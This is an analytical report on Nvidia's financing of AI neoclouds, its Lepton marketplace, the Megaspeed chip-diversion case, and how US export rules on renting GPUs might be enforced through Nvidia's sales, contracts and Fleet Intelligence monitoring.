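CoreWeave expected to spend $30 billion to $35 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. That is more than four times what Nvidia has directly invested, or agreed to invest, in all AI clouds since 2023. CoreWeave also had a $99.4 billion backlog of signed contracts at the end of March 2026, according to Measured AI. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unused capacity was originally worth $6.3 billion, about 6% of that backlog. Also in March, CoreWeave arranged an $8.5 billion loan backed by its contract with Meta, at an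 interest rate of about 5.9%. It was CoreWeave's first debt with an investment-grade rating.

Neoclouds can also rely on the credit of companies other than Nvidia. Google has guaranteed the leases at all five of Fluidstack's American sites. Meta's deal with Nebius includes a $15 billion option tied to capacity that Nebius hasn't sold, which resembles one of Nvidia's backstops. TechSpot reports that Nebius's customers are also paying it more than $9 billion in advance in 2026. SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2026 that lenders will accept a backstop from an investment-grade hyperscaler in place of a signed customer.

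Nvidia matters more to a company with fewer options. For example, it guaranteed up to $860 million of Nscale's rent in Ward County, Texas. According to Measured AI, this guarantee made it possible to finance the landlord's project. By October 2026, $32 billion of Nvidia's $102 billion in cloud and data center lease commitments was directly with neoclouds, according to Tunguz.

Funding from other sources can also become expensive very quickly. In one week that October, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, another AI cloud company, fell 15% to 20%, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, according to Parekh. At that yield, even a large neocloud would find it hard to borrow instead of relying on Nvidia. Nvidia's share of the funding seems modest in ordinary times, but it could be decisive for a company that has to refinance in a bad month.

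### Operating software

Nvidia's drivers run on practically all of its GPUs. There is no good measure of Nvidia's share of the software that manages whole clusters. SemiAnalysis tracks 323 GPU clouds, and Nvidia names four of them that run parts of DSX OS, though others may use it too.

There are plenty of alternatives. Take the problem of keeping a training job going when a server fails. Nanos and colleagues compare three products for this:

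- TorchFT, a free tool from the PyTorch developers at Meta, lets the rest of the job continue. In early tests it made comparable jobs more than 10% slower.
- Amazon's tool keeps spare copies of the model in the memory of other GPUs. It works only on Amazon's cloud.
- TorchPass is a commercial product from a company called Clockwork.

None of the three tools belongs to Nvidia, though Amazon's supports only jobs written with NeMo Megatron, Nvidia's training software. Nvidia's code can therefore run in a cloud that Nvidia does not control.

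Good neoclouds also have a commercial reason to keep control of their own operations. Experienced providers told Nanos and colleagues that they keep 2% to 6% of their machines as spares to replace any that fail. Customers notice the difference, and the better clouds can charge more or win a contract over a rival at the same price. A cloud that left all of this work to a standard Nvidia package would lose some of that advantage.

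Even if every neocloud adopted DSX OS, customers' work wouldn't pass through Nvidia, because most of its software runs on the neocloud's own computers.

### Lepton's share of capacity

When Nvidia launched Lepton in May 2025, it promised "tens of thousands" of GPUs, which means fewer than 100,000. CoreWeave, one of Nvidia's partners, had 250,000 at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI, which cites the company's listing prospectus. Lepton's announced supply was therefore less than 40% of CoreWeave's fleet. By the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about 500,000 GPUs running, so the supply announced for Lepton was less than about 20% of that fleet.

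Comparing Lepton with the world's computing supply is harder, because Nvidia didn't say which chips it was offering. They came to less than 100,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H100s, or less than about 250,000 if they were all newer Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 2.5 H100s each. The table uses both limits. The figure for OpenAI's computing supply also comes from Epoch AI, and all comparisons are for the end of 2025.

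| Compared with | H100-equivalents | Lepton's share if all H100s | Lepton's share if all Blackwells |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's running GPUs | 781,000 | Under 13% | Under 33% |
| Computing used by OpenAI | 1.7 million | Under 6% | Under 15% |
| All AI chips running worldwide | 16 million | Under 0.7% | Under 1.6% |

The last row compares Lepton with the global stock of chips at the end of 2025, which was larger than when Lepton launched in May. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so in May it was probably about half its year-end size. Lepton's share at launch could therefore have been twice as high, but that is still only about 3%, and it assumes every GPU was a Blackwell.

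Nvidia hasn't published a newer figure for Lepton. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that world capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, so Lepton would have needed to grow as fast to keep this small share. These percentages are also upper limits on what Nvidia offered, and developers may have rented much less.

### Ways around Lepton

A developer who doesn't want to use Lepton, or whom Nvidia turns away, has four main alternatives, listed here roughly in order of capacity. The categories overlap.

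| Route | Best evidence of its size |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Five companies own 71% of AI computing power, but use much of it themselves |
| Rival chips | About 35% of new computing power in late 2025, mostly inside Google and Amazon |
| Direct contracts with neoclouds | CoreWeave had about 500,000 GPUs running at the end of 2025 |
| Independent brokers and marketplaces | No reliable total |

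The largest AI developers already bypass Lepton. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* finds that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Customers this large rent on a scale that no marketplace has offered. Microsoft's contract with Nebius for one building in New Jersey reportedly covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which is more than Lepton had in total at launch.

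Direct contracts also leave very little for a marketplace to sell. TechSpot reports that 98% of CoreWeave's $2.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from committed contracts. The remaining 2%, about $52 million, would pay for about 8,000 GPUs running nonstop for the quarter at $3 per GPU-hour, or fewer than 4,000 at CoreWeave's list price of $6.16 for an H100.

A small startup can realistically rent from a hyperscaler, through an independent marketplace or directly from a neocloud. Lepton's partners all have their own sales channels, and Nvidia hasn't announced any rule that would stop them from renting to a customer Nvidia had turned away. In a shortage, the startup might have trouble finding GPUs anywhere, but avoiding Lepton would hardly make the search harder.

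Using rival chips is harder, since a developer may have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's. Rival chips also aren't always available. Epoch AI quotes an industry analyst who says that Google itself has to install large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs. Cerebras, which rents out very large chips of its own design, has been so short of capacity that it is temporarily renting back systems it had already sold. Google and Amazon both considered renting out AMD's GPUs but decided that too few customers wanted them.

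But a determined buyer can switch to other chips. Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders for TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the gigawatt of chips due in 2026 would be about 600,000 units. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, that is nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, at least five times the most Lepton could have offered at launch.

### The case for a "synthetic hyperscaler"

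Adding up layers in this way might miss how well they work together. The strongest argument of this kind is Clark Tang's *Nvidia Is Speedrunning the Creation of a Synthetic Hyperscaler* (August 2026), which argues that Nvidia is assembling the equivalent of an Amazon or Microsoft cloud out of other companies' data centers. Tang is a partner at the investment firm Altimeter. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but he discloses that he or the firm may hold positions in the companies he discusses, so he may profit from the stock he is making the case for.

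Tang describes a hyperscaler's job as partly financial and partly operational. The financial part is buying hardware cheaply, pooling the cost and renting out the machines so that customers don't have to buy their own. The operational part is writing software that makes the hardware easy to use. Hyperscalers traditionally kept their machines busy by dividing them among many customers, and earned operating margins of 35% to 40%.

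Tang argues that AI made that approach less useful. In a large training job, one slow server holds up all the others, so customers care more about the speed of the whole cluster than about how many people can share a machine. Hyperscalers also wanted to replace Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that costs $10,000 to make would sell for $40,000. A custom chip supplier with a 25% margin would charge about $13,300 for a chip that cost the same to make. Tang also thinks the hyperscalers were too slow and too choosy about sites.

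Neoclouds moved faster and accepted margins of about 20%. If their other costs were the same, they could charge 19% to 25% less than a hyperscaler. But unlike a hyperscaler, they couldn't borrow to build before they had customers.

On this account, Nvidia now supplies both the operations and the finance that were missing. It offers DSX OS, its data center designs and Dynamo, a program for running trained models efficiently. It also provides financial backstops and takes a share of revenue. Tang compares this to the way hyperscalers share machines among customers, since both spread the risk of idle hardware over a large fleet. The $500 billion financing platforms would then bring in outside money on a much larger scale.

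Common data center designs also make GPUs better collateral for loans, because another operator can take over a failed company's chips. Tang also points out that CoreWeave has rented out A100s, a chip from 2020, under contracts that run through 2029. Critics object that the new money will be tied to Nvidia's designs. Tang calls this "a moat dressed up as a risk."

Tang is right that these pieces reinforce one another. A neocloud that follows Nvidia's design may find it easier to get Nvidia's backing, and a lender that has financed one such site can assess the next more quickly. Lepton's figure of about 1% doesn't reflect these effects.

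### What the synthetic version lacks

The most important thing Nvidia lacks is a direct relationship with the customers. TechSpot, in a sympathetic account of Tang's theory, notes that Nvidia has done all this without owning the buildings, the power contracts or the customer relationships. Those relationships are central to a hyperscaler's business. Amazon knows who its account holders are, sets their prices and can close their accounts, and Nvidia can do none of this with CoreWeave's customers. Structure Research wrote in 2025 that selling services directly would quickly make Nvidia a hyperscaler, but that Nvidia was holding off, at least for the time being.

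The financial half is also less complete than Tang suggests. TechSpot points out that nobody has disclosed any of the $500 billion as committed. Tang argues that the financing isn't circular because outside firms decide independently whether to lend. SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big to fail?* (2026) replies that "independent capital is not independent demand." If customers don't appear, it makes little difference to a neocloud who financed its data center.

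Nvidia's existing support spreads only a small part of the risk of idle machines. Even in their peak year, the AI cloud agreements could replace only about a sixth of what Measured AI estimates neoclouds were earning in mid-2026. A hyperscaler, by contrast, carries that risk on its entire fleet.

Neoclouds also behave like independent companies. They bid against each other for the same contracts, on price and on how well their clusters run. Some deal with Nvidia's rivals, as Vultr and Crusoe do with AMD. Nvidia lists Fluidstack among the companies that made GPUs available through Lepton, yet Google guarantees Fluidstack's leases, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's order for TPUs is tied to a data center Fluidstack is developing.

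Tang himself credits competition among neoclouds with making them faster and better than the hyperscalers. If Nvidia started deciding their prices or customers, it would weaken that competition, which he thinks makes the system work. His theory is more convincing as an account of how Nvidia protects its chip sales than as a description of one big cloud.

### Would there be fewer neoclouds without Nvidia?

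Nvidia's support may have made the rental market less centralized by sustaining companies that would otherwise have failed or sold themselves to a larger rival.

The neoclouds' accounts make this plausible. CoreWeave had an operating loss of only $49 million in the second quarter of 2026, but it owed $640 million in interest, about a quarter of its revenue. Nebius had an operating loss of $176 million. Both companies are far below the 20% margins in Tang's argument, partly because they are paying for equipment that has just started to earn money. Smaller neoclouds usually pay more to borrow. They may also pay more for hardware, since hyperscalers get servers for 5% to 10% less, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI cites.

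Without backstops, some of these companies would probably have built less, and hyperscalers would have bought more of the chips. Epoch AI and Dylan Patel both think that Nvidia cultivates neoclouds to prevent this. But the shortage and large contracts from Microsoft and Meta also helped neoclouds, so it is hard to say how many owe their survival to Nvidia. The industry was already growing fast before Nvidia's biggest commitments. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* found that neocloud revenue passed $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, three times the level a year earlier.

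A market with many companies can still depend heavily on one backer. In October 2026, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asked how many young AI clouds the market and Nvidia could support. A month later, Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" and that operators should bring their own capital and buildings with power. Tunguz warns that this would return bargaining power to the hyperscalers. The share of Nvidia's data center revenue from buyers other than hyperscalers fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in one quarter, but the change is too small to attribute to stricter financing.

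If Nvidia does cut back, the weakest neoclouds may have to sell their GPUs and leases. Hyperscalers could buy them, which would concentrate ownership further. Nvidia could also help a neocloud it trusts take them over, which would give Nvidia more influence over fewer companies. That would centralize the market more directly than anything Lepton has done.

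## What did the Megaspeed case show about Nvidia's checks on a partner?

Nvidia can police rented GPUs only if it can tell when a partner is breaking the rules. The best-documented test of that ability is the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that became an Nvidia Cloud Partner in 2023. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025. US prosecutors are now investigating whether Megaspeed's chips went to China illegally. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

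### From a gaming company to a $4.6 billion customer

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company whose owners include the Chinese central government, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). In early 2023, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, who became a Megaspeed executive. She is not related to Jensen Huang.

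That November her company sold Megaspeed to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later Megaspeed became an Nvidia Cloud Partner. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarizes these details from a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation.

Megaspeed's ownership mattered because its later purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Only weeks before the sale to Tan, the United States had widened its controls to cover companies headquartered in China.

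Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Its Malaysian subsidiary imported about $1 billion of Nvidia equipment in the three months from June 2024, and roughly another $1 billion over the next nine. Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion of imports, or about 136,000 chips, by November 2025. Its total is higher partly because it includes imports to Indonesia and covers a longer period. Neoclouds often buy hardware with other people's money, but Megaspeed hasn't explained who funded purchases worth about 800 times its 2023 year-end cash.

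Most of the equipment in the Malaysian records came from Aivres, a California server company. Its owner, Inspur, is a Chinese company under US sanctions, but legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is American.

### What Nvidia says it checked

Nvidia's compliance team reviewed Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that a company based outside China wholly owned and operated it, with no Chinese shareholders. The ownership records support this, since Tan is Singaporean. But at the shell company's address, reporters found an accounting firm whose employees didn't know how to reach him. A Megaspeed human resources manager said Tan was never in the office and that most of the directors were based in China.

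This evidence raises doubts about who was operating Megaspeed that a list of shareholders can't resolve, but it doesn't prove that the company had a hidden Chinese owner. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, saw "many red flags", while Nvidia officials said there had been none.

The timing of the partnership is also odd, because Nvidia admitted Megaspeed four days after the company's sale closed. If Nvidia reviewed the new owner first, it either did so within those four days or started before the sale closed. Nvidia hasn't published the date of its review.

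The site visits are harder to assess. In September 2024 a US export control official inspected Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Officials then passed their concerns to Nvidia, three people told The New York Times. Roughly another $1 billion of equipment arrived after the inspection.

Nvidia's own staff visited Megaspeed several times. Jensen Huang told the Senate that on one visit Megaspeed refused to let them inspect some boxed servers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Huang said this led Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to put Megaspeed on a no-ship list.

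Nvidia calls the block voluntary and dates it to June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its Megaspeed sales records. Nvidia points out that the government had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent a formal letter requiring a license to supply it (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

Nvidia sounded much less worried in public. In October 2025, four months after the block, a spokesman said employees had visited that week and "found no evidence of diversion". He called Megaspeed "a small commercial cloud". Nvidia also confirmed that Megaspeed hadn't placed an order for months, but did not explain why.

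Nvidia's later explanations for the block differ. On December 1, 2026, Jensen Huang told House investigators that he did not recall or know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Two days later he gave the Senate the account of the boxed servers. A few months earlier, Teter had reportedly told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity about Alice Huang. More than one of these reasons could be true, but a good record of the decision would make it easier to tell which are.

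### The equipment that didn't add up

In 2025 Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centers seemed to account for, but it found no clear evidence of illegal shipments to China. Some of the hardware could have been in storage, since many neoclouds wait months for buildings and power.

Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips were there.

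Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, describes Bloomberg's later findings, which are more damaging to Nvidia's account:

- Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. The count was 50,000 too low.
- Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.
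- Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia blocked it.

The undercount is more than a third of Bloomberg's total of 136,000 chips. Nvidia may have received poor records from server makers, but it can't confirm that every chip is in place if it doesn't know how many there are.

The November imports are also hard to reconcile with the block. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has let it send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but 17,544 GPUs would fill more than 240 racks. Perhaps a server maker bought the chips before the block and delivered them afterward. If so, Nvidia stopped its own shipments but not those of companies that resell its chips.

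Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant. The reason is not public. Any servers in those buildings may now have to move, so Nvidia's earlier visits there are little evidence of where the servers will end up.

### Moving chips and renting them out

Reports on Megaspeed often confuse whether its chips physically went to China with whether Chinese companies used them over the internet. Sending restricted chips to China without a license was illegal throughout. Renting chips located in Malaysia to a Chinese customer was largely lawful at the time, though a rule from November 2026 now restricts some of these rentals.

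The evidence for the rentals is good. Bloomberg identified the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a client, and the human resources manager said most clients were Chinese. Nvidia argued that US rules allowed Megaspeed's cloud business.

The evidence that Megaspeed's chips went to China is much weaker. In October 2025, US officials suspected it but had no conclusive proof. In December 2026, New York Times reporters found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at three companies in China with ties to Alice Huang and her family (The Straits Times, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, 2026). Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 had newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow in China. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg separately traced a GB300 rack at a Chinese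 data center linked to Huang to the server maker Gigabyte.

These findings suggest that restricted chips reached companies close to a former Megaspeed executive, but not that the chips passed through Megaspeed. The 400 servers came from Super Micro and Gigabyte, while Megaspeed's main known supplier was Aivres. At eight GPUs each, the servers would hold only about 3,200 GPUs, or about 2% of what Megaspeed imported. Super Micro said it did not do business with the companies, and Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter.

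### Where the inquiries stand

In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments published a timeline of the US investigation, which TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement* summarizes. The table gives each inquiry's latest public status.

| Inquiry | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Opened in 2024; checked Megaspeed in Singapore with local police in June 2025; later paused its work |
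| Justice Department | Leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed as of November 2026 |
| Singapore police | Investigating possible breaches of local law as of October 2025; had detained Alice Huang earlier that year |
| Malaysian government | Had seen no clear evidence of violations by December 2025 |
| US Congress | House and Senate committees still gathering evidence in December 2026 |
| Nvidia's board | Opened an independent investigation of Jensen Huang in November 2026 |

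Neither the United States nor Singapore appears to have charged Megaspeed. A Justice Department official said on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Nvidia's part in the Commerce inquiry is disputed. In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents on the case and said their superior, Jeffrey Kessler, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the agents declined to meet and that Kessler told them to follow the rules strictly. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause the inquiry.

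The emails may not have caused the pause, since prosecutors often take over a case that may become criminal. But Commerce was relying on Nvidia's records to investigate one of Nvidia's customers while Nvidia's lawyer was contacting the agents about the case. A government that wants to police GPUs through Nvidia would often be in this position.

### Huang's testimony

In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips". He blamed the complicated supply chain between Nvidia and the data centers.

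Huang was speaking about smuggling in general and did not admit that Megaspeed had taken part. Two days earlier, he had said in his prepared statement for the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He told senators he first learned in 2025 that it might be diverting them.

Senator Andy Kim asked Huang about companies that rent out computing power, including to customers who might have links to China's military. Huang replied that these users are "not my customers" and that knowing who they are is "a real problem for the world, for us" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This is the clearest public statement from Nvidia that it doesn't know who rents many of its chips.

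Huang's other answers suggest that the ownership review had gaps. He said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent press reports. In *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, a partial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026), he says he had never heard of the holding company through which Alice Huang once owned Megaspeed. He also said Nvidia had not blocked Megaspeed because of its ownership.

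Huang may not be the best witness on Nvidia's checks. In the House interview he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). He said Teter was responsible for checking customers. Nvidia's compliance staff may have done careful work that he couldn't describe.

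### What a site visit can establish

Inspectors who visit a site can establish that certain machines were there that day. To learn more, they need a complete list of serial numbers and the freedom to choose which machines to see.

With both, they don't have to check everything. Suppose 5% of a neocloud's servers have gone missing and inspectors ask to see 60 chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one missing is:

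1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The calculation fails if the list of servers is incomplete, because inspectors won't ask to see a server they don't know about, or if the neocloud can refuse to open a box. Nvidia reportedly had both problems at Megaspeed. After a visit like that, Nvidia could truthfully say it had found no evidence of diversion without having shown that the chips were there.

Electricity use is another check. The 17,544 GB300s would need about 37 megawatts to run, so a site that draws much less can't be using them all, though the unused ones could still be in storage.

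Even if an inspection confirmed that all of Megaspeed's GPUs were in Malaysia and running, it would not show whether the people using them were in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. To find out, Nvidia would need Megaspeed's customer records, and Nvidia's published partner terms don't require neoclouds to share those.

### The incentive to look harder

Nvidia could easily have afforded to lose Megaspeed. The roughly $2 billion of purchases in the Malaysian records equaled less than 2% of Nvidia's $115 billion in annual data center sales, and part of that money went to server makers. But the account was growing, and Morgan Stanley had projected that Megaspeed would buy up to $3.2 billion of Nvidia's best computers over the following year. Losing it would probably have hurt the sales staff responsible for Southeast Asia more than Nvidia's shareholders.

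The law also gives Nvidia mixed incentives. Huang's defense is that Nvidia did not sell restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. The more a seller learns about a suspicious customer, the harder that defense is to use. But US export rules count deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, although prosecutors would have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate.

Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He says he doesn't believe she worked for them, and China rejects the claim. No public evidence shows that the relationship influenced sales to Megaspeed, and Senator Ruben Gallego, one of Huang's harshest critics at the hearing, said he did not think it had. Still, compliance staff might find it awkward to investigate a customer whose executive is close to their boss.

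The scandal may have changed these incentives more than any rule did. Huang lost his job for 11 days in November 2026, and on November 30 Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer and require overseas buyers to use location software.

### Does one case say much about the program?

The Megaspeed case doesn't show what share of Nvidia's partners divert chips. Reporters and officials investigated the company because it looked suspicious, and it has little in common with a listed American company like CoreWeave, which publishes its accounts and main shareholders.

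Other alleged smuggling cases also leave it unclear how well Nvidia checks its cloud partners. The joint US statement mentions 17 defendants in six investigations. In a letter to the Commerce Department, members of the Senate Banking Committee argued that alleged fraud "among key Nvidia partners" meant Nvidia's monitoring might be grossly inadequate. But "partner" can also mean a server maker or distributor, so these cases may be better evidence about Nvidia's supply chain than about its cloud program.

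The case is better evidence of how closely Nvidia checks its existing cloud partners. Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, and it had recent ties to China and very little cash, so it should have received more scrutiny than most. If Nvidia lost track of 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, it is unlikely to have better records on a small partner that nobody has asked about.

Nvidia also has ways outside the partner program to check on buyers. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro in late 2024 to audit their customers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's legal department was behind its strongest measure against Megaspeed, the block on shipments. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia says it stopped supplying the company.

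## Which rules could be enforced through Nvidia, and by whom?

Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed by refusing further sales, which any seller can do. A government that wanted to police rented GPUs might also ask Nvidia to write rules for neoclouds into its contracts, monitor machines while they run, or close a customer's account on Lepton. The table shows how much control each of these four measures gives Nvidia.

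| Moment | What Nvidia can see | Who is bound | Sanction | Documented use against a neocloud or its customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a sale | The buyer, its declared owners and the planned site | Buyers, and sellers that need an export license | No new chips | Yes, at Megaspeed |
| By contract | Whatever the neocloud has agreed to report | Partners and companies that Nvidia finances | Loss of partner status, support or money | None public |
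| While machines run | Identity, health and rough location of enrolled GPUs | Non-US neoclouds, once a new requirement starts | Not announced | None public |
| At a Lepton account | The account holder and the machines it uses | Lepton's customers | Loss of the account | None public |

### Before a sale

US law already forces Nvidia to turn down some orders. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, confirmed this on May 31, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS had created doubt about the requirement a year earlier by dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan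 for licensing AI chips worldwide.

NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the guidance didn't require data centers to stop using chips that Chinese companies had bought in the meantime, and that it let suppliers keep servicing those chips. Control at the point of sale usually has this weakness. A neocloud that expects to need more GPUs has a lot to lose if it is cut off, but one that already has all it wants can ignore the threat.

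A government can also attach conditions to a license. In January 2026 BIS began to consider some sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists some of the conditions: the exporter has to certify that US supply is sufficient, have the chips tested by an American third party, and show that there are customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

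According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the people and companies expected to rent the chips over the internet, if they or their parent companies are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. For these sales, at least, the government expects the seller to find out who the end users are. But a list of expected users can't show who logs in a year after the chips arrive.

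### The November 2026 rule

Until recently, US law mostly didn't restrict renting chips. BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

A rule in force since November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. It is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing limits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

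The rule controls chips going to data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries anywhere. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes different companies responsible for getting a license depending on when the Chinese customer appears. The table draws on that text and on Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

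| Situation | Who needs a license |
|---|---|
| A seller knows that new chips will go to a data center serving such a company | Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips |
| A data center starts serving one after its chips have arrived | Its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer |
| A data center was already serving one before the rule | The data center, within 90 days (by February 17, 2027) |
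| Chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The exporter, whoever the end customer is, unless the buyer has a US headquarters or parent |

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers. The typical cluster of 1,024 H100s exceeds it, so the rule applies to fairly ordinary neocloud contracts as well as the giant ones. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

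An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites that it runs as one, because Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work over a network. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected neoclouds without any of them needing a license under this part of the rule. This would work well for running finished models but poorly for training one large model, since the GPUs couldn't exchange data fast enough. An aggregator that joined the five might turn them into linked data centers and so face a legal problem that the separate neoclouds don't have.

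The responsibility of a chip seller such as Nvidia or Dell depends mainly on what it knows at the time of the transaction. It has to investigate its buyer, including any indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. After that, the neocloud does most of the checking. It has to identify each large customer's ultimate parent and keep doing so as customers change. This division is sensible because the neocloud signs the contracts and can stop the service.

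A neocloud in Malaysia may have no US office that officials could search or fine. BIS instead threatens data centers that miss the 90-day deadline with "future export restrictions". It can do this only because the neocloud's next GPUs will come from Nvidia or another company that must obey US law. The US government would thus use the chip supply to make the neocloud enforce the rule on its customers.

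Nvidia announced on November 30 that it was implementing the rule worldwide, but it is too early to know how well this works. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change the threshold. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, so there may also be disputes over those rentals.

### By contract

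Nvidia could require more of neoclouds than the law does, but neither its published partner terms nor the public part of the Ohio guarantee requires anyone to check who uses the machines.

Software licenses don't give Nvidia much power to enforce rules either, since most of its cluster management software is open source. Nvidia has more leverage through its drivers and paid software, because it could withhold updates or support. That would gradually hurt a neocloud, but it would also hurt every innocent customer on the same machines. There seems to be no public case of Nvidia doing this because it objected to a neocloud's customers.

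Nvidia plans a contract term, described in its November 30 announcement, that will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, so that they can prove to BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. It has given no start date for the requirement, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out. Nvidia also hasn't explained what will happen to a neocloud that refuses, or whether the requirement covers chips already sold.

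Companies will probably agree to install Nvidia's fleet intelligence tool if they think it will help them get chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at International Computer Concepts, an American hardware supplier with a base in Malaysia, as saying that if promising to install the tool helps win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

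### While the machines run

In December 2025, Nvidia first described the monitoring service as "opt-in" and installed by the customer. It was meant to help data centers find overheating chips and wasted power. In 2026, Nvidia made it available for free to all owners, operators and renters of its data center GPUs.

Nvidia's launch post explains how it works:

1. The operator installs Nvidia's agent program on each GPU server.
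2. The agent reads the machine's condition and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service.
3. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings, and signs the result with a digital certificate stored on the chip.
4. A separate Nvidia service compares the result with the expected values and reports a pass or a fail. It does this every day, or whenever the operator asks.

The last two steps, called attestation, make it hard to pass off one GPU as another, because a copied serial number wouldn't come with the right signature. But attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older H100s and H200s but can't prove their identity this way. Most of the servers that reporters found at the Chinese companies tied to Alice Huang contained H100s or H200s.

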